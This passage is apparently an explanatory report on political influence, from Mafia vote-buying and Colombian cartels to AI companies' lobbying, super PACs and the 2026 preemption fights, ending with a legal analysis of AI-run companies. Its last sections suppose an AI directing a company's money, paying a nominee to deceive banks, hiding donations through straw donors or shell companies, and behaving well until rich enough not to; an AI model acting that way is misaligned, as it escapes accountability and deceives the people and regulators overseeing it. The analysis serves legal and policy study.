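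Between 1958 and 1983 the Christian Democrats' lead over the Communists outside Sicily shrank by about 17 percentage points. The simplest estimate is that this went with a gain of about 3.5 points for the Christian Democrats in Mafia towns. But the police list of Mafia towns was crude, and the Mafia might have grown stronger where the party protected it. To deal with both problems, De Feo and De Luca used a police inspector's map of the Mafia in 1900, decades before the party existed, to predict where it would be strong later. The estimated gain then rose to about 13 points. In the province of Palermo that would mean 60,000 to 102,000 votes, close to the 75,000 to 100,000 that a former Mafia member had claimed.

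I am more convinced that the effect exists than I am of its size. The higher figure assumes that towns with an old Mafia presence would otherwise have reacted to the Communists' rise as other towns did. De Feo and De Luca got similar results when they compared Mafia towns only with their neighbours, which supports the assumption. They found no statistically significant effect in Senate elections, where seats did not depend on national totals. This fits their explanation, but it means the evidence comes from only one chamber.

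The Mafia seems to have received construction work in return. As the national race tightened, the share of workers in construction rose more in Mafia towns than in other towns, by 1.4 percentage points on the simple estimate and 4.5 on the higher one. The average share across Sicily was 12 per cent. The evidence here is weaker, because the effect disappears when each Mafia town is paired with a neighbour, though building jobs may have spilled over into those neighbours.

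### What was due to money and what to violence

The Mafia's influence over votes depended on fear. It killed 353 people outside its own ranks between the end of the war and 1992, including 56 politicians, trade unionists and journalists. De Feo and De Luca point out that a church or a union can mostly influence only its own members, while the Mafia could make outsiders vote against their wishes.

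Violence also works without much money. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Within two months 222 had done so, and the FARC had killed two, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. The donations to Samper's campaign are the nearest Colombian example of money without much violence. They bought a promise, but the donors still went to prison. Rubio concludes that Escobar owed his main successes to kidnapping rather than bribery. The effects of bribery and kidnapping on the extradition ban cannot be separated, because one cartel was paying delegates while the other was taking hostages.

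Money without violence bought smaller things, such as individual congressmen and good lawyers, who kept the Cali cartel's drugstores open through several criminal investigations. But the traffickers could seldom hold political benefits in their own names. Colombia's paramilitaries, private armies that also traded in drugs, relied on friendly politicians to protect their government contracts and their influence over how oil royalties were spent. In 2001 their leaders signed a secret pact with legislators and officials. After it became public in 2006, prosecutors pursued nearly a hundred members of Congress for links to the paramilitaries.

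Traffickers also had to spend their wealth on violence. Escobar taxed other traffickers to finance his war against the state, and in 1992 he had two of his partners killed for refusing to pay. Their friends joined the Cali cartel and the paramilitaries in hunting him down, with support from Colombian and American agencies, and he died in December 1993.

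## The AI industry's political spending, 2023 to 2026

Colombia's traffickers hid their payments to politicians, and accounts of the amounts still differ. American AI companies must report what they spend on lobbying, and the super PACs funded by AI executives and investors must name their donors. Those filings cover only part of the industry's influence, because much of it involves no spending that companies must report. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account, but it predates most of the election money.

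### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. They showed interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

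| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, at private meetings or dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers and supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold what they know, or release only the flattering parts | 9 |
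| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and want to be near famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which influences officials | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies reward or oppose politicians | 4 |

The counts are based on what well-placed outsiders had noticed, which may differ from what worked best. Donations ranked low, although Andreessen Horowitz had announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not.

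Most of the interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. Capture would have been hard to prove, because Carpenter and Moss's test for it starts from a clear account of the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most worried that industry pressure would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed Stigler's concern that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors, and one of them thought it hardly applied when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

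Later research has tested one possible channel of influence, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This fits the interviews, only one of which had mentioned flooding officials with information. But a study of public comments cannot show what companies tell officials in private or choose not to tell them.

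Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities searched news coverage of major AI events for a wider range of methods. They identified 27 patterns of corporate influence and found the techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are useful for finding methods that journalists notice, but they seldom show whether a method changed a decision.

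### Lobbying

Lobbying is the best-documented form of political spending. According to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, compared with Meta's $5.1 million. OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as two years earlier, according to a Financial Times count reported in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

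In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. These figures total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total for the same companies and months at $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting rules. Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code, and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. By the watchdog's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

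Growth rates are even less certain. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI's spending nearly doubled in a year to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million. But a year earlier the newspaper had put OpenAI's spending for the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million, which would make the increase about 23 per cent.

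These are ordinary sums for large technology companies. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The totals also do not show what a company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing can name a bill without showing whether the company supported it.

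The companies had urgent reasons to lobby. In June 2026 the government used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), developers want a say in how officials decide such cases, and in rules on data centres and on publishing models' parameters.

Nvidia has had the clearest success. It increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, so his personal access may have mattered more than the company's lobbyists.

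Even this success was fragile. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. In November, Huang resigned over a personal scandal involving a former executive of a major customer. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump pressed it to. Members of both parties then tried to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

### The fight over federal preemption

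The industry's main legislative aim has been a federal law that preempts state AI laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Companies say that differing state rules are expensive to follow. Their opponents reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI rules, so overriding the states would leave little regulation.

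CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It is a good example of agenda-setting because anyone who accepts it will discuss state laws as a cost to the budget before asking what they protect people from.

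On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass the moratorium (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

After Congress refused to override state AI laws, the administration tried to do so by executive action. An executive order of 11 December 2025 required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to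 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Pressure on individual states has had mixed results. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending. In February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a committee without dissent but died in the senate. Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in a primary four months later with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

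In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a compromise in June 2026 that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the suspension. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for leading developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As of early December 2026, neither chamber had passed it.

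### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation and federal preemption, began operating in August 2025, a month after the 99–1 vote. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors.

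Public First started some months later to oppose it and to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. Even with that condition, the donation may free up the nonprofit's other funds for other uses.

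Both networks, like Fairshake, have one arm for each party. Public First spends money in support of regulation, which contradicts Brendan Steinhauser's claim, quoted in Infobae, that all the money is against it. Steinhauser runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But a donor who wants regulation can also have a commercial motive. One 2024 interviewee suggested, much as Dickinson does, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do.

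The amounts the networks spent depend on who is counting.

| Whose count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's own, in NDTV Profit | Public First, whole election | More than $63 million |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, whole election | At least $54 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| The Intercept, from FEC records | Both networks, congressional primaries | $50.7 million |
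| The Intercept, from FEC records | Both networks, general election up to late October | $8.5 million |

The first two figures add up to $117 million, almost 50% more than Tech Influence Watch found. One reason for the gap is that Tech Influence Watch counts only congressional races, while Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Public First may also have included costs that are not reported as spending on particular candidates. The last figure comes from The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

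### The New York 12th district primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on AI developers. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district.

According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge counted $21.3 million in combined spending from federal records, about $2 million less. Even the lower figure is 42 per cent of what the networks spent on all congressional primaries that year. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

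Leading the Future had shown that a legislator who writes a state AI law may face millions of dollars in opposition spending. If that frightened other legislators, it could have been worth more than the seat. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry had exchanged one supporter of regulation for another. Two other legislators who wrote prominent state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in the House that year with Public First's help.

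Nobody can say whether the $8.1 million defeated Bores. His supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one and he still lost, which suggests that voters had other reasons for their choice and makes the race poor evidence that pro-regulation money works.

After Bores lost the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he dropped a promised gift of a further $25 million to Leading the Future. That was three times what the network had spent against Bores. NDTV Profit reports that the network's part in Bores's defeat also mobilised advocates of AI safety.

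### Results in November 2026

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit published its tally, with two of its races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

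Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive race in the general election. They backed the Republican, Darline Graham, with $4.8 million by Stan's figures, or $4.1 million by NDTV Profit's. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that usually elects Republicans. Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats did well across the country, so the AI money may have had little to do with these losses.

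Public First did better where a candidate already had a record on AI. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her primary in North Carolina with Public First's support. Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, had already introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Such candidates were reliable allies before they received any money, as Ansolabehere and colleagues would expect, and the money mattered if it kept them in Congress.

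### Voters, candidates and donors who turned away

Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. A candidate could therefore lose more votes by appearing close to the industry than its advertisements would win. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

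Some candidates accepted the donors' help and then took positions the donors did not want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who had received nearly $600,000 in support, stayed closer to the donors' position by stressing American innovation.

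A donor cannot hold a politician to a bargain, as Escobar found with Betancur. A super PAC can threaten to spend money supporting an opponent at the next election, but that threat is weaker when the donors' cause is unpopular, because the politician can run advertisements saying that the donors oppose them.

Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left.

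### Why access may still pay

Leading the Future's spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to gain access than to win elections. A representative with no serious opponent will probably serve for years and may remember who supported her. Sledge suggests that the industry may only want a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation. Opponents need to win only once to stop a bill, as with the energy and climate bills of earlier years.

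The new Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes to advance, so an AI bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican votes. The industry can stop the bill by keeping 41 senators on its side, and President Trump can also veto it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election.

The same rule works against the industry on preemption, because a deadlocked Congress that passes no federal safety law also leaves every state law in place. Democrats now hold 30 of the 50 governorships, six more than before the election, and many of their candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. The industry can therefore succeed in Washington and still face new state rules, and it would have to fight each bill separately.

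### The White House accord and the new Congress

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta reached an agreement with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls on the development of their systems, board supervision and outside audits. The agreement is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae.

Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 had worried about this kind of arrangement because they thought companies that announce their own safety practices set the terms of later regulation. The accord could also calm the public without supervising much, as Olney said of the railroad commission, unless the auditors are independent and publish what they find. Official scrutiny has continued, with the FTC sending Anthropic and OpenAI civil demands for information about safety incidents and privacy policies.

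The new Democratic majorities in Congress take over in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Such rivalry can delay a law even if the industry does nothing. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

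House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. It has more than two dozen members. Maloy and two Democrats published the outline of another AI bill.

The FRONTIER Act has moved further from what the industry wanted. On 19 November Trahan proposed that it override only weaker state laws, leaving stricter ones in force. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and she may go ahead without him. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that preserves the states' power to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority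 in National AI Framework*.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that companies wanted a consistent national approach and that preemption was not an objective in itself. Fiefia responded to proposals for a three-year freeze by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Whether the industry's influence can be reversed

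*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments might find themselves unable to restrain AI development if they decided to. One is the influence of AI companies. Others include the spread of untracked AI chips and the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy. Peter Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

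Barnett expects AI companies to gain economic and political power and to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from building it. The companies could also use their own systems to persuade the public. Barnett cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. He thinks the companies' influence would make society more dependent on AI and states less willing to accept international inspection.

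Barnett nevertheless rates this influence as reversible, as he does only four of the 15. He rates five others, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. He does not argue for each rating separately, but events in 2026 give some support to this one. Voters turned against the industry within about a year, its largest super PAC network lost donors, and the House bill closest to its aims changed to protect stricter state laws.

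The ratings also have to be read together. If companies delay a law for three years and then lose their influence, Congress can pass it late and lose little if nobody has built a dangerous model in the meantime, but the law will come too late to contain a dangerous model whose copies have already spread.

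## Could a company run by an AI lawfully lobby and donate?

Human executives made the spending decisions at the AI companies that spent money on the 2026 midterms. An AI-controlled company could fill in the same forms, most of which have no field for who or what makes a company's decisions.

Suppose two American citizens, Ana and Ben, own Larkfield, a fictional company that sells invoicing software and makes $10 million in profit on $50 million in annual revenue. Ana is president and Ben is treasurer, but an AI writes the code, sets the prices, hires contractors and decides where the money goes, and they sign whatever it gives them. The AI recommends that Larkfield hire lobbyists, give $2 million to a super PAC and bid for a federal contract.

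### What Larkfield must sign and disclose

| Step | Main US rule | Who signs | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the company | State company law | Whoever files the papers | The public sees a name and a local agent, but no owners |
| Reporting the owners | Corporate Transparency Act | Nobody, if the company is American | Nothing |
| Opening a bank account | Treasury rules on identifying customers | The person opening the account | The bank learns the main owners and one person who manages the company |
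| Paying tax | Federal tax code | An officer, under penalty of perjury | The tax authority learns the income and one responsible person |
| Hiring a lobbying firm | Lobbying Disclosure Act | The lobbying firm | The public sees the client, its issues and roughly what it paid |
| Giving to a super PAC | Federal Election Campaign Act | The super PAC's treasurer | The public sees the company's name, address and gift |
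| Bidding for a contract | Federal procurement rules | Someone authorised to bind the company | The government learns of any parent company and certain past offences |

Larkfield is a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware allows only natural persons to be directors of a corporation. An LLC needs no directors, and its members can agree to do whatever the AI decides. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also point out that Delaware and Wyoming let people form an LLC without naming its owners.

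Congress tried to end this anonymity with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The act exempted large businesses, but only those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States. An AI-run company like Larkfield might earn $50 million with a staff of three, so the original rule would have covered it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, and on 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what US persons had already reported, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The permanent exemption took effect three days later, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the United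 States must still report their foreign owners.

Banks are therefore the main private check on who runs Larkfield. A bank must have reason to believe it knows its customer's true identity. It also asks for the name of anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, and of one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Ana can honestly give her own name, because she holds the office and could overrule the AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants a "responsible party", a person who can in practice direct the company and its money, and Ana also meets that requirement. Larkfield pays about $2.1 million in federal tax on its profit at the 21 per cent corporate rate.

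Hiring lobbyists is easier. The lobbying firm has to register within 45 days and then file quarterly reports that name Larkfield, list the issues the firm raised and give its fees to the nearest $10,000. It must also disclose any foreign entity that owns at least a fifth of Larkfield or directs its activities. The form has no question about whether a human decided to hire the firm.

Larkfield might disclose even less if it hired nobody. The act defines a lobbyist as an individual, meaning a human being, and a company has to register its own lobbying only if it employs a lobbyist. If the AI itself wrote to every congressional office in Larkfield's name, and no employee contacted officials, the company would apparently have nothing to register. Congress passed the act in 1995, when it had no reason to consider lobbying by an AI.

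Super PACs can accept Larkfield's $2 million. FEC rules treat an LLC as a corporation if it has chosen to be taxed as one, as Larkfield has, so the gift counts as the company's own. Larkfield must tell the super PAC that it is eligible to give. No foreign national may take part in the decision to donate. An AI is probably not a foreign national, even if a foreign company trained it, because the legal definition covers foreign individuals, governments, parties and organisations. But if a foreign engineer had instructed the AI to support a particular candidate, the engineer would have taken part in the decision and the gift would be illegal.

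The contract would limit when Larkfield could donate, because federal contractors may not make political gifts, even to super PACs, from the start of bidding or negotiations until the work is finished. Larkfield could lawfully give $2 million in March and bid in June, but it could not give again while the bid was pending. Ana and Ben could still give their own money, as Musk did while SpaceX held federal contracts.

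For ordinary contracts, the government mostly relies on what Larkfield certifies about itself. For classified work, the company's senior manager and security officer need personal security clearances, and officials examine foreign ownership and influence. Investigators who interviewed Ana for a clearance would have a good chance of finding out that she could not explain her company's decisions.

### Owners who follow the AI's advice

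Everything Larkfield has done so far appears lawful. Campaign finance law does not require donors to decide for themselves where to give, and many rich people follow their consultants' advice on donations. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) predicted that autonomous systems could be so useful that people would grow complacent and leave them in de facto charge, and noted that company law has few or no rules about them.

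Directors and managers normally owe a company's owners some care, and a manager who signs without reading may breach that duty. But Larkfield's owners, Ana and Ben, are also its managers, so they are the only people with a right to complain about their own conduct. Outside investors would have more reason to sue, so an AI-controlled company attracts less scrutiny if it grows from its own profits instead of raising money from them.

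The weakness of this arrangement for the AI is that Ana and Ben really own Larkfield, so they can dismiss the AI, sell the company or stop the donations whenever they like.

### People paid to pose as owners

An AI could try to avoid that risk by finding people to own a company only on paper. Suppose the AI earns its first money through freelance programming, then pays Carla $5,000 a month to put her name on a new company, give the AI its passwords and never interfere. The customers are real and the software works, so the revenue is as honestly earned as Larkfield's.

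Unlike Ana, Carla has to lie to the bank. She says that she manages the company, although she has agreed not to. FTX got its bank account with a similar lie. The IRS does not accept a nominee, someone with only limited authority to act for a company, as the company's responsible party. Knowingly making a false statement to a bank or a federal agency can be a crime even if nobody loses money.

Carla's false answers do not by themselves make the company's donations illegal. If the company gives $2 million to a super PAC in its own name, the super PAC reports the true source of the money, and only the AI's role stays hidden. The donation becomes unlawful if the company hides that it is the source. For example, to keep the company out of the news, the AI might pay Carla a $2 million bonus and tell her to donate it in her own name. The company would then be giving through a straw donor, as Alameda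 did through FTX's executives, even though it could lawfully have given the money itself.

Carla could lawfully donate a real bonus that she was free to keep. Prosecutors would look for evidence that she was not free to keep it, such as an instruction from the AI or a payment timed to match the donation. An AI that works through e-mail and chat would leave a good deal of such evidence unless it deleted the records.

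A shell company can serve the same purpose as Carla. If Larkfield created an LLC with no business of its own, gave it $2 million and had it donate the money, the public report would name only the LLC. The law forbids giving in the name of another "person", which includes companies. But the FEC, whose members have often deadlocked, has been slow to act against such gifts.

In the UK, a political party may keep a gift of more than £500 only if it comes from a permissible donor, such as a registered voter, a trade union or a UK-registered company that carries on business there. The party has 30 days to check the donor and return the money if the donor does not qualify. A British Larkfield with real customers would qualify, even with American owners, and could give directly to a party, which no company may do in a US federal election. But it would need at least one human director, and Britain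 publishes the names of people with significant control over companies and now requires them to verify their identity. In 2025 the government also proposed that a company's earnings in the UK or Ireland should have to cover its donations, and in 2026 it brought an elections bill to Parliament. The earnings test would stop many shell companies from donating, but not a profitable AI-run company.

### A company with no human members

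Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that a company run by an AI does not need human owners. In his simplest version, an LLC's only member writes an operating agreement that puts software in charge, then resigns. Critics reply that many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days.

Bayern's second version avoids this problem. Ana forms two LLCs, A and B, each with an agreement that the company will do what the AI decides. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, but no human belongs to either.

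Other lawyers have objected that courts would not allow this because it is too strange, judges would fear robots taking over, or law exists to serve human beings. Bayern (2019) rejects such objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. On an Oxford University blog, Bayern (2019) also asks how a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. He adds that American states generally accept how another state has organised a company, so one permissive state would be enough.

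His reading of the statutes is more persuasive than his confidence about the courts. Judges can disregard a company's legal form when someone uses it to cheat, and two companies that own each other would look suspicious as soon as one was sued.

LoPucki (*Algorithmic Entities*, 2021) accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it dangerous. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, where it helps most to have nobody who can be imprisoned. He also argues that governments, particularly American ones, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, and that states competing for company registrations have little reason to find out. The end of ownership reporting for American companies strengthens his point.

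Such a company would nevertheless have trouble with everyday business. Unless it hires somebody, it has no human manager to name to a bank and no responsible party to name to the IRS, and an employee who only follows the AI's orders is in much the same position as Carla. Donating might be easier. If the company pays tax as a corporation, the FEC's rules treat its gift as a corporate gift. If it pays tax as a partnership, the rules also attribute the gift to its members, but A and B own each other, so tracing the members would never lead to a human being. Neither Congress nor the FEC wrote the rules for such a case, and a court might well decide that the person who set up the AI was the real donor.

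### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, and lawmakers in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, and companies have it as well as humans. Tennessee's law, Public Chapter 781 of April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

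These laws would hardly affect Larkfield, because the company is already a legal person and its AI has never claimed to be one. According to AI Frontiers, the four laws leave open whether something that is not a person may run a corporation. This is curious in Tennessee's case, because one reason the law's sponsors gave for it was that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Tennessee, Wyoming and Utah also let some companies govern themselves by software that carries out their members' votes automatically, according to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*.

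Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, goes further. It would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any legal entity and void any such appointment. It would attribute any assets an AI generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and would require owners to supervise AI systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the legal database Ungovr. Missouri's *HB 1746* contains a similar declaration that AI is neither sentient nor a person.

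The ban on appointments would block Bayern's companies if Ohio's courts applied it to them, but Ana, who keeps the title of president, could go on obeying the AI. The rule on assets would matter more for donations. If money managed by an AI belongs by law to whoever deployed the AI, investigators have a person or an ordinary company to treat as the donor. The supervision duty would also give Ana a reason to read what she signs.

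Supporters of these bills want to keep human beings accountable, and one argument for the bills is that an AI with property rights could lawfully gather resources and power. Opponents answer that a ban closes off useful options early. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* opposes the bills but admits that personhood could make AI less safe in this way. It takes no strong position on whether to grant personhood.

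### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of Ohio's bill. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a new kind of company that AI systems openly run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

A-corps are meant to make somebody answerable when an AI causes harm. An AI can copy itself, work in groups and disappear, so it is hard to tell which AI did something, and harder to punish it. Each A-corp would therefore have a unique number and a secret digital key. The AI manager holding the key could give other AIs limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check an AI's permission against a public registry before dealing with it. Any action taken with a valid key would legally be the A-corp's, and the company could not argue that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority.

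The registry should connect each company to human owners, who would have to identify themselves, and changes of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded. The company's money should also give its AIs a reason to obey the law, because if an A-corp lost its assets in a lawsuit, its AIs could no longer buy the computing power they need to pursue their goals. A-corps that gave broad permissions to AIs with conflicting goals would waste their money and fail, so over time the surviving A-corps would be those with consistent goals.

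Arbel and colleagues do not expect companies to do this voluntarily, because a money launderer prefers a customer nobody can trace. They would eventually require AIs that act in public to work through A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do.

A mandatory registry would remove much of Larkfield's ambiguity, because a senator's staff could look up whether the company that hired a lobbyist was run by an AI. The registry would not settle whether such a company may donate, and Arbel and colleagues leave the full list of an A-corp's powers to policymakers. Congress might try to forbid A-corps from spending on elections, but their owners could challenge the ban under *Citizens United*. A court might rule that the decision does not protect a company whose human owners did not choose the message, though the owners could reply that they chose the AI.

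The proposal also has to deal with an AI that behaves well only until it is rich enough to stop. Arbel and colleagues answer that a lawful route to wealth makes breaking the law less attractive, that the state can seize an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help restrain a rogue one. These arguments hold for crimes a court can punish, but they are less convincing for lobbying and donations, which are lawful and which a company could use to weaken the rules that restrain it. Arbel and colleagues also concede that a human owner might take all the profits as dividends, although an owner with a successful company might let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, much like a salary.

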